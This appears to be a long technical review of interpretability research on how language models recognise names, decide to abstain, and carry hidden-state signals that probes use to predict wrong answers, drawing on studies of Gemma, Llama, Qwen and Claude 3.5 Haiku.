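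The best feature in Gemma 2B, an earlier model, predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, which is well above chance but leaves many errors undetected. The test left out questions about players because the model abstained on nearly all of them. Gemma 2 9B had similar features.

In ordinary web text, the feature in Gemma 2B is active on passages about things that nobody has established or disclosed, such as a news report in which the cause of a fire "remains under investigation" or a game announcement that doesn't yet name the platforms. It therefore seems to represent missing information in general, and the model may also apply it to information that it lacks itself. The researchers tested the feature only as a predictor of errors and did not steer with it, so the model may never use it.

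### Do the features matter in ordinary use?

Steering a feature with a large push can change a model's answer, but the push may take the feature far beyond any value it has on a real question. The changed answer therefore doesn't show that the feature normally affects answers. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the two features from Gemma 2 2B.

They first reproduced the original findings. On 800 names that Ferrando and colleagues had held back for testing, the known-entity feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-entity feature did so with 0.75. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised abstention on 400 questions from 33% to 79%. The steered rate was 92% when they counted stock phrases, as the original study did, instead of having a language model judge the whole reply. The counting method may therefore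 explain part of the original "almost 100%".

Che and Li then measured how active the unknown-entity feature is without steering. On 400 new questions about unknown names, it never exceeded 32, while the published steering raises it to about 118. Setting it to 15.5, which is high but within the normal range, raised abstention from 37% to 38.5%, a change that could easily be chance. Setting it to 118 raised abstention to 49%. This effect is smaller than in the original experiment, probably in part because they changed only the last token of the name and not the tokens after it.

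They also swapped the features' values between matched questions. The assistant abstained about 28 percentage points more often on unknown names than on known ones. If the unknown-entity feature caused this difference, copying its value from an unknown name to a known one should make the assistant abstain about as often as it does on unknown names. Copying the value reproduced only 12% of the difference, and copying in the other direction removed 7%. For the known-entity feature, the figures were 5% and 20%. None of the four effects was clearly different from zero, but with only 148 pairs of questions, a moderate effect would have been hard to detect.

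A different test of the known-entity feature used things with two names, one common and one rare. Gemma 2 2B answered more questions about a video game correctly when the questions used the name "Battlefield Play4Free" instead of "BFP4F", and across 500 pairs of names the common one raised accuracy by 11 points. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the value of the known-entity feature recovered none.

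Recognition may still affect abstention. Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown names. In Gemma, giving unknown names the values of known ones along this direction removed 61% of the difference in abstention, while giving known names the values of unknown ones reproduced only 27%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 7% and 89%. Most likely, the models spread information about recognition over many features and positions, and the two published features capture only a small part of it.

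That would also explain why removing the unknown-entity direction from all the weights had a large effect in the original study, while changing it at one token had little. Che and Li found the same contrast with a direction for declining instructions. Removing it everywhere lowered refusals by 45 points, compared with 5 points when it was removed at one position. But an edit to every layer also disrupts anything else that uses the direction, so it is weaker evidence about what the feature itself does.

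Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found another feature in Gemma 2 2B that was active on 88% of questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and on none about real ones. Amplifying it up to 50 times did not change how often the model abstained, perhaps because the feature is in layer 22 of 26, which may be too late to have much influence. Probes in the same study separated invented and real names perfectly from layer 5 onwards. But the length of a name's input vector, before any layer had processed it, was enough to sort the names with 83% accuracy, so names like "Norlandia" may be easy to spot from their rare word pieces alone. Galeone and colleagues reply that one attention head also distinguished obscure real names from common ones almost perfectly, which is better evidence that the model represents how familiar a name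 is.

### Recognising a name and knowing a fact

Labelling a whole name as known or unknown leaves out partial knowledge. For 1,865 of the 3,669 names in the study by Tamoyan and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B could recall at least one fact but failed on at least one other. Under Ferrando and colleagues' rule, a player would count as known if the model got his team and birthplace right, even if it always got his date of birth wrong.

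Tamoyan and colleagues therefore labelled single facts and trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the unfinished sentence, where the model has information about both the name and the question. The probes reached an AUROC of about 0.90 in both sizes of Gemma 2. However, a fact counted as "known" if more of the right answer's tokens ranked among the model's top 500 predictions than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. A model could meet this standard and still give a wrong answer, so the probes may detect that it has some relevant information rather than that it will answer correctly.

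### Newer models and other languages

The original study tested models from 2024 in English. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve assistants on Polish names. Seven of the assistants, from the Bielik and PLLuM families, had extra training on Polish, and the other five came from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families. The test used the names of 1,200 real athletes, cities, writers and musicians, from obscure to famous, and 240 invented names.

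In the largest model of each family, a probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93, using the hidden state before the answer began. A classifier given only the letters of the name reached 0.79, so spelling could explain some of the probe's performance, but not all of it. In the Polish-adapted models, the probe's score also rose with the number of views a person or city had on Polish Wikipedia. The rank correlation was 0.57 in the largest Bielik model, compared with about 0.1 in the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models tested. Extra training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one PLLuM model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another, which suggests that the signal partly reflects how much text about something a model was trained on.

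The signal doesn't depend much on the language of the question. When Brzezinka put the same names into English questions, probes trained on the Polish questions kept at least 96% of their AUROC in the six models tested. With names that were not in their training data, the probes kept 98 to 100% in the Bielik models but only 74 to 93% in the Gemma 4 models. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) also found that, in several languages, models encode the difference between known and unknown questions in their middle and upper-middle layers.

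Steering also works in a newer model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Brzezinka steered it with the difference between its average hidden states for famous athletes and for obscure or invented ones. Pushing famous athletes towards "unfamiliar" raised abstention from 24% to 100%. Pushing the others towards "familiar" lowered it from 73% to zero, and the model then wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Random directions of the same size never made it abstain but garbled its text. The pushes were at most about 40% of the length of the hidden state, much smaller than those in the original study, but Brzezinka applied them at every position while the model wrote, and tested them on the same 42 athletes per group used to compute the direction.

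A model can also abstain for reasons that have little to do with recognition. Gemma 4 abstained in 52 to 64% of its answers about real people but only 3% of those about cities, which looks more like general caution about biographies than a check of what it knows. In Kazei's experiments, Qwen3-1.7B abstained on 147 of 784 questions, all about events after its training data ended. It never abstained on questions about obscure older facts, and it got about two-thirds of them wrong.

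These models are all small, with at most 14 billion parameters, though Anthropic has traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial assistant. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models in Brzezinka's study gave 1,600 answers each and never abstained, even when the name was invented. Yet their hidden states separated real names from invented ones about as well as Gemma 4's did. These three models therefore had a signal that could have served as a knowledge check, but they showed no sign of a working check, because that would have to affect whether they answered.

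## How does recognising a name stop a model from declining to answer?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They concluded that it declines to answer questions by default, and that recognising a familiar name or topic switches this default off. The model can therefore wrongly attempt an answer when it recognises a person but doesn't know the particular fact the user wants.

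### How researchers trace a circuit

The sparse autoencoders in the Gemma studies show which features are active, but not how one feature affects another. Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a replacement model, which keeps the original model's attention sublayers but uses features to approximate the output of its MLPs. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

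For each prompt, they copy the attention patterns from the original model and add error terms to make up any difference between the two models' numbers. The input to each feature is then a simple sum:

hₜ = Σ aₛwₛₜ

Here aₛ is how active an earlier feature s is, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to a later feature t. Feature t becomes active only if the total, hₜ, passes a threshold. If wₛₜ is negative, the connection inhibits t, making it less active.

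An attribution graph is a diagram of these influences for one prompt, from its tokens to the model's next token. A full graph can have millions of connections, so software removes the less important ones and researchers group similar features by hand. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and on to "Austin", as well as a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

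The graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same output in a different way from the original. In a small test model, the largest replacement without error terms predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. The error terms correct for these differences, but nobody can interpret them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing the features in Claude itself. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

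### Abstention as the default

Lindsey and colleagues invented a person called Michael Batkin and gave Claude the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". They left out the usual conversation format, so Claude continued the text as a base model would. It answered "Pickleball" and then explained what pickleball is. This was a generic guess, like "Portland" for Brenda Johnston.

When a user asked which sport Batkin plays and requested a one-word answer, Claude apologised and said it couldn't find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. The same network had guessed when the prompt wasn't formatted as a conversation, so training Claude as an assistant had not removed its tendency to guess, but the conversation format made it abstain.

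The researchers traced the first token of the apology, "I", and found two groups of features with opposing effects. Features related to sport raised the scores of sport names, while a stronger group, which they call "can't answer" features, raised the score of "I". The "can't answer" features tend to be active when an assistant questions the premise of a request or says it lacks enough information.

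The "can't answer" features get some of their input directly from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, which is the evidence that the model abstains by default. They also get input from a group of "unknown name" features, which are activated by the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and by a general feature for first names. The "unknown name" label reflects the group's role in the circuit, since the text that activates these features would suggest only that they represent surnames. A name therefore seems to count as unfamiliar unless something else in the network indicates otherwise.

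When the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, Claude answers "Basketball". The "can't answer" features are inactive or much weaker, because features specific to Jordan inhibit them. The Jordan features also activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features too. Lindsey and colleagues compare these to the features that Ferrando and colleagues found in smaller models.

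Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a "can't answer" feature becomes active when its input is above 2. The conversation format adds 4 and the "unknown name" features add 3, so the total for Batkin is 7 and the feature is active. For Jordan, the format still adds 4, but the "unknown name" features add nothing and the "known answer" features subtract 5. The total is −1, so the feature is inactive and Claude answers.

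Both names push the model towards naming a sport, but the Jordan features also raise the score of "Basketball" itself. This is some evidence against the view of Hicks, Humphries and Slater that a model generates true and false answers by the same process. The two processes share many steps, but only the one for Jordan includes information about the person.

An ordinary attribution graph shows only active features, so it would not have revealed that Claude answers the question about Jordan because the "can't answer" features are inactive. The researchers therefore compared the two prompts and included features that were active in at least one of them. Ameisen and colleagues consider the omission of inactive features a general weakness of the method, since a researcher needs some idea of which of the millions of them might matter.

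### Switching the features on and off

If this account of the circuit is right, strengthening the "known answer" features should make Claude name a sport for Batkin, and weakening them should make it less likely to answer about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues tested both predictions and also changed the other two groups of features.

| Question | Change to the features | Most likely ways for the reply to begin |
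|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | None | "I", the start of an apology (99.7%) |
| Batkin's sport | "Known answer" strengthened | Chess (51%), tennis (14%), hockey (9%), "I" (9%) |
| Jordan's sport | None | Basketball (99.9%) |
| Jordan's sport | "Known answer" suppressed | An opening that leads to words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" (91%) |
| Jordan's sport | "Can't answer" strengthened | "I" (54%), basketball (34%) |
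| Jordan's sport | "Unknown name" strengthened | Basketball (99%) |

The clearest result is for Batkin. Before the change, chess had a probability of about 0.01%. After it, chess was the most likely answer, even though Claude had received no new information about him. Suppressing the "can't answer" or "unknown name" features also made chess the most likely answer. So these features were keeping Claude from guessing, as the graph had suggested.

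The results for Jordan are less clear. Suppressing the "known answer" features stopped Claude from answering normally, but it gave a word like "Hypothetical" rather than the apology it gave for Batkin. The request for a one-word answer may have contributed to this. Strengthening the "unknown name" features didn't make Claude abstain at all, and when the researchers strengthened them further, its output broke down before it abstained. But in Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown-entity feature was enough to make the model abstain about LeBron James. The "unknown name" features in Claude may contribute to abstention only when nothing more specific opposes them, or the researchers may have found only some of the features involved.

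Like the steering experiments on Gemma, these relied on very large changes, between 5 and 20 times the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried an intervention at several layers and used the one where it had the largest effect. The experiments are therefore more reliable evidence of the direction of the features' effect than of its size.

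### A paper that Karpathy did not write

The researchers also studied an error that Claude made without any steering. When a user asked it to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is famous in Karpathy's field, but he did not co-write it.

It is easy to see why Claude would pick this title once it had started to answer, but harder to see why it didn't abstain. It did abstain when the user asked for a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Anthropic study. Claude apologised and said that Batson might be a researcher, but that it had no reliable information about a specific paper of his.

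For Batson, the circuit worked much as it did for Batkin. The "can't answer" features were active, with input from the conversation format and two "unknown name" features, and none of the "known answer" features were active. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features by a factor of 5, Claude replied that Batson had written several papers but that it couldn't confidently give a title. At a factor of 15, it described him as an American author whose famous works included "The Batson Principle", about ethical decision-making in business.

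Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy without any intervention, though more weakly. They inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" and "known entity" features, the "can't answer" features became more active, and with strong enough suppression Claude declined to answer.

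Lindsey and colleagues infer that the circuit misfired because Claude recognised Karpathy's name, which stopped it from declining to answer even though it couldn't recall the title of one of his papers. The museum guide might make the same mistake if she had seen Vandermoor's name on posters for years. She would start to answer the visitor's question because the name was familiar, and then have to come up with a city.

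The misfire account is better supported than the alternative that Claude has no check at all, because the same features were involved when Claude abstained for Batkin and Batson, and changing them in the Karpathy case restored abstention. This case also differs from that of the donor, who doesn't know where Vandermoor was born and speaks anyway. If the misfire account is right, Claude's internal signal wrongly indicated that Claude had the knowledge, so Claude had no warning to ignore.

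### Was it the check that failed?

One version of the reply in the Karpathy case makes the misfire account less certain. In it, Claude said that the ImageNet paper was mainly written by Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton, then named "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write. This version may come from a run in which the researchers had partly suppressed the "known answer" features, but that wouldn't have taught Claude the title of a real paper.

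So Claude had at least one correct answer to the question. The "known answer" features, then, arguably should have been active, and the error came from recalling the wrong title first. On this reading, the error is more like "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", where a knowledge check doesn't help because the model does know about the subject. Suppressing the features would still make Claude abstain, but on a question it could have answered.

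It is also unclear why such weak activity was enough to stop Claude from abstaining. For Batkin, the "known answer" features were at 28% of their level for Jordan, and Claude still abstained. Features specific to Karpathy may have directly inhibited the "can't answer" features, as features specific to Jordan did, or it may matter more which "known answer" features were active than how active they were overall.

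Lindsey and colleagues say the circuit might reflect some knowledge of what Claude knows, or might only produce a plausible guess about whether Claude knows the answer, based on who the question is about. The guess would usually be right for a question about a famous athlete's sport, since a model that has come across Michael Jordan's name has almost certainly come across basketball too. It would be less reliable for a question about the titles of a researcher's papers. The researchers expect more advanced models may have more sophisticated versions of this circuit.

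The circuit seems to check for knowledge rather than truth, because it affects the first token of the reply, before Claude has written any title. But this doesn't completely rule out a role for the candidate answer, because Claude might have had a title in some form before it began its reply about Karpathy. In another experiment in the same study, features for "rabbit" were active before Claude wrote the first word of a rhyming couplet's second line. The experiments didn't test whether the "can't answer" features respond to a title that Claude has in mind but hasn't yet written.

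The wording of an abstention also reveals little about the process behind it. Claude replied that it couldn't "find" a record of Batkin, although the circuit only registers whether the name is familiar and doesn't look anything up. When strong suppression made it abstain about Karpathy, it asked for more context but still said that he had written numerous influential papers. Its explanations are unreliable in other areas too. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the standard method of carrying the one, but the attribution graph showed one path estimating the size of the total while another worked out its last digit.

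### Does the circuit exist in other models?

The study gives detailed evidence about a few prompts and almost none about how common such misfires are. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they describe as a biased sample, and even then they explain only a small fraction of what the model does. The Karpathy reply is the only error they trace to this circuit without first inducing it, so it can't show what share of Claude's invented answers have the same cause.

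The method also misses any effect a feature has on attention, because it copies the attention patterns from the original model. This could matter a lot, because the entity features in Gemma 2 2B did affect attention. If the same is true in Claude, an attribution graph would not show it.

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since applied the method to small open models. In their follow-up on the website Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that many of the original findings also hold in these models, including the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin in Gemma 2 2B. Their examples don't include the abstention circuit. They also note that each graph traces what happened on a single prompt, so finding a general rule such as "abstain unless the name is familiar" requires comparing many graphs.

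Experiments with other methods have given mixed results. Che and Li changed an early layer of two models so that unknown names looked more like known ones, which made the models abstain less. They then restored the recognition signal at a later layer to its original value. This brought back only 26% of the lost abstention in Llama 3.1 8B and 9% in Gemma 2 2B, so most of the effect must have taken some other route. Che and Li also cite a 2026 study by Caio Vicentino on a Qwen model, in which removing several features at once increased hallucination, but steering a single feature did not improve calibration. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) looks for the competition between answering and abstaining in attention heads and MLP sublayers instead of in features.

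Not every assistant abstains by default. On PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects that range from famous to obscure, Kazei found that Llama abstained 62.9% of the time and Qwen only 1.7%. A model that almost never abstains could still have features that recognise names, as the Polish experiments showed, but those features would have no default abstention to switch off. In Llama, a probe could also predict from the hidden state whether the model would abstain. It was about 18 percentage points more accurate on PopQA than the best classifier that used only the prompt's text, and about 25 points more accurate on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions.

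## Can a model's internal state predict that its answer will be wrong?

A model's hidden states may contain information about how likely its answer is to be wrong, even if the model never abstains. Since 2022, researchers have trained classifiers to look for this information. The classifiers usually reach an AUROC between about 0.7 and 0.9 on questions like those used in training. They often do much worse on other kinds of questions, which makes it harder to tell what they are detecting.

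### How to build an error probe

To predict errors, researchers train a probe on the model's hidden states from questions it has already answered, labeling wrong answers 1 and right answers 0. A probe that uses hidden states from the end of the question can predict an error before the model writes anything. Hidden states from the answer can also give the probe information about what the model wrote.

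The probe is usually a logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and w·h is the result of multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the products. Adding the constant b gives a score, which σ converts into a probability p that the answer is wrong. Training adjusts w and b to bring p close to the labels, without changing the language model.

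Suppose hidden states had only three numbers, and training gave w = (1, −0.5, 2) and b = −0.5. A question about Ilse Vandermoor produces h = (0.6, 1.2, 0.8). The score is 0.6 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, so p is about 0.75. A question about Rodin produces h = (0.2, 1, −0.4), so the score is −1.6 and p is about 0.17. If the model gets the Vandermoor question wrong and the Rodin question right, the probe has ranked the pair correctly. AUROC depends only on such rankings, so it would be the same if the two values of p were 0.30 and 0.29. A high AUROC therefore doesn't mean that p is accurate as a probability.

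Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, report typical results for a plain probe of this kind. For each of three Qwen3 models, they trained the probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on almost 18,000 others. The AUROC was about 0.76 for all three models, although the largest has over 50 times as many parameters as the smallest.

### Early experiments

Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested two approaches with Anthropic's models of the time. In one, the model proposed an answer and then gave the probability that it was true. In the other, the model learned to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. For this, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model on the share that were right. The largest model, with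 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new TriviaQA questions. A model can therefore learn to predict its own errors, but because the training changed the whole model, the result doesn't show that a simple probe could have read the prediction from the original.

The model's prediction also depended on information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance that it knew the answer. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, even though training for this prediction had used only questions without added context.

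A prediction like this could reflect what the particular model knows, or only how hard the question is for anyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text, using questions that only one of them got right. On average, each model gave itself a 46 to 48% chance of being right on the questions only it got right, and a 41% chance on those only the other got right. So the predictions contained a little information about the particular model.

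In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) tried to predict whether statements were true from a language model's hidden states, without changing the model. They reasoned that a model needs to represent falsity to predict text well, because a writer who has just said that the sun orbits the Earth is likely to correct the mistake. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a small neural network on five, and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% with the open model OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give about 50%. OPT itself scored only about 54% when they showed it a few examples and asked it to judge the sentences.

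Most of these sentences followed a fixed pattern, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". On 245 sentences that OPT had written itself, the classifier's best accuracy was 64%, or 71% with an adjusted threshold. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) tested it on other model-generated facts and also found that it didn't generalise well. The original experiment tested only whether sentences were true or false, despite the word "lying" in its paper's title.

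### Semantic entropy

Researchers can also look for uncertainty in a model's outputs by asking it the same question repeatedly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and measured how widely the answers were spread across the groups. Another model put two answers in the same group if each implied the other, so "Ghent" and "She was born in Ghent" would count as one answer.

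Suppose the museum's chatbot answers the question about Vandermoor's birthplace ten times. Four answers mean Ghent, three mean Antwerp, two mean Bruges and one means Brussels. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28

The semantic entropy of ten answers is 0 if they all mean the same thing and about 2.30 if they all mean different things. A high value suggests that the chatbot is guessing.

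Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy without the grouping scored 0.691, and a probe on the model's final hidden state scored 0.687. The grouping sometimes separates answers that should count as the same. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly flagged the model's answer as a guess.

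Semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model makes every time. If a model answers "Chicago" all ten times when asked where Barack Obama was born, the entropy is 0, just as it would be for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, and use "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. An invented answer isn't always arbitrary. If a model knows nothing about Brenda Johnston but has a strong default answer, it might say "Portland" every time.

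They also infer that arbitrary guesses make up a major share of all errors, because semantic entropy did better than methods that could have caught other kinds of error too. This inference is weaker than it sounds, since the probe in the comparison may have missed errors only because it read the wrong hidden state.

Sampling ten answers takes a lot of compute, so Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to estimate semantic entropy from a single hidden state. The probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset, and did only slightly worse when given the hidden state from before the answer began. The highest scores may be inflated, because one dataset contained many yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for varied answers, and a probe could do well just by recognising them.

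A better test gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer along with each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although it had not been trained on such passages.

On datasets not used in training, these probes predicted wrong answers better than probes trained directly on right and wrong answers, by an average of 2 to 11 AUROC points, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that this is because uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world. If so, hidden states may contain better information about whether the model would give the same answer again than about whether the answer is true.

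### Reading the answer itself

How well a probe predicts errors depends heavily on which token's hidden state it uses. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) let models answer in full sentences and compared probes at different tokens. In the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the most useful token is the last token of "Hartford", because that word determines whether the answer is correct.

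For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral assistant on TriviaQA, a probe had an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last token of the reply and 0.85 at the exact answer. On maths problems, the AUROC was 0.74 at the last token and 0.92 at the exact answer. In most of the models and datasets that Orgad and colleagues tested, the signal was strong just after the question, faded as the reply began and peaked at the answer.

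This pattern is consistent with probes using two sources of information. Before the model replies, a probe can detect only whether the model is likely to do well on the question. Once the model has written "Hartford", its hidden state can also reflect how well that word fits. The second source seems closer to what checking truth would require, although a word can fit well and still be wrong.

### Predicting errors from the question alone

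Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, examined how much a probe can predict before the model answers, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, then used the difference between the two averages as a direction, instead of fitting a logistic regression. A question's score is its position along that direction.

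The researchers found the direction using TriviaQA and then tested it on other questions. For comparison, they trained a classifier for each model that used only a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Questions | Hidden-state probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
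| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text classifier did better in five of the six models. A good score on familiar material is therefore weak evidence about the model's internal state, because topic and wording already predict many errors. The hidden states become more informative on new kinds of factual questions, where the patterns the text classifier learned no longer help. Neither method helped much on the word problems, perhaps because errors there often arise partway through the working.

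The models' stated confidence was usually less informative than the probe. Llama 3.3 70B was a clear exception in simple arithmetic, where its stated confidence predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the probe.

Some models answered "I don't know" to certain questions, which clustered at the low end of the direction, below the questions the models answered incorrectly. Some wrong answers had very high scores. For example, a Mistral model said the author A. A. Milne was born in 1892, when he was born in 1882. Milne is well known and the answer was off by only one digit, so a probe that uses only the question would have been unlikely to predict the error.

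Giving each question a single right-or-wrong label causes another problem, because a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) therefore trained probes to predict the probability of an error. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that were wrong as the target, so four wrong answers gave a target of 0.4.

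Their probe also used the hidden states of every token in the question, not just the last one, and combined them into a weighted average, ĥ = Σ αⱼhⱼ, with learned weights αⱼ. They tested it on five models with up to 9 billion parameters and three sets of questions: SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. Qwen3.5-9B gave the best results, with AUROCs of 0.86 on SQuAD, 0.82 on Natural Questions and 0.75 on HotpotQA. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.69, 0.66 and 0.63. Asking the models how confident they were never gave an AUROC above 0.61.

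Using error rates instead of right-or-wrong labels improved the result in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and made no difference in the other two. Waiting until the model had answered usually helped further, by as much as 14 points on HotpotQA. Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained a separate probe for each model and dataset, so these figures don't show how well the probes would transfer.

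### Flagging invented names in long answers

Long answers may mix correct details with invented ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score each token as the model writes it. They had models write long answers about topics such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation and labelled it as supported or not. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a test with planted errors, Claude caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the correct details.

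The probe applies the logistic formula to every token, and a name or date receives the highest score of any of its tokens. This helps with a phrase like "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong. The main results were for two Llama models:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, long answers | Llama 3.3 70B, long answers | Llama 3.3 70B, medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
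| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The medical questions came from a dataset not used in training. The adapters are small trainable additions to the language model's weights, so the last row partly reflects what the model learned during the probe's training. The linear probe is better evidence of what the model's internal state contained before that training.

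Despite these high scores, the probes still make many mistakes. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported details, the better probe caught only about 70% of the invented ones. Obeso and colleagues also stopped Llama 3.3 70B whenever a token's score got too high and replaced its answer with an abstention. On a set of difficult short questions, the model normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations by a worthwhile amount also removed about half of the correct answers.

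### Do the probes work on new tasks?

A probe that detects errors in general should work on any task. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes transferred only between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts, and concluded that models have several separate encodings of truthfulness. Mrykhin and Malykh found even weaker transfer with Gemma 3 12B. They used datasets of trivia, maths and medical exam questions, training probes on two and testing them on the third. The plain probe's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. A more flexible version, which also added trainable vectors to the model's input, reached 0.63 on trivia but did no better on the other two.

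The probes for long answers did transfer to maths. A linear probe trained on names and trivia answers detected wrong solutions to competition problems with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.86. The probe may have transferred because it runs while the model writes the solution, whereas a question-only probe has to predict the result in advance. The scoring method might also have helped, because each solution received the highest score of any of its tokens. Longer solutions therefore had more chances of a high score, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions.

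Probes work surprisingly well on text from other models. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe on one model to check text from another, the AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the first model's own text. Mrykhin and Malykh found that the best detector for a given model's answers was typically the largest model they tested, rather than the model that generated them. So these probes can't be relying mainly on information available only in the model that generated the text, such as a trace of having guessed. They seem to detect whether the text fits what the reading model has learned, and larger models have learned more.

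### Does the model use what the probe reads?

An accurate probe shows that hidden states contain information about likely errors. This casts doubt on the claim that a model's output is unconnected to any internal representation, at least if "representation" includes an estimate of reliability. But it doesn't show that the model has a mechanism for checking its answers, because the model may never combine the numbers in its hidden states the way the probe does.

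*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes on true and false statements to draw the stronger conclusion that "the model is determining the truth of a statement" in its early to middle layers. But the probe, not the model, sorted the statements into true and false, using labels that people supplied.

A similar problem affects *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), which trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe was right more often than the model itself. The model may have had information that it failed to use, or the probe may have learned from the correct answers to combine clues that the model never combines. Only an intervention on the hidden state could distinguish these explanations. Stopping Llama 3.3 70B in the middle of an answer doesn't show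 that the model would have used the signal itself, because external software acted on the signal.

A successful probe may not be detecting truth. One that reads only the question has no written answer to assess, so it resembles the first half of a knowledge check. One that reads the answer might detect that "Ghent" is false, or only that the model has seen little to connect Vandermoor with Ghent. Either signal would produce a good AUROC on invented details, but only the first would catch an error like "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace, where the association is strong but the answer is wrong.

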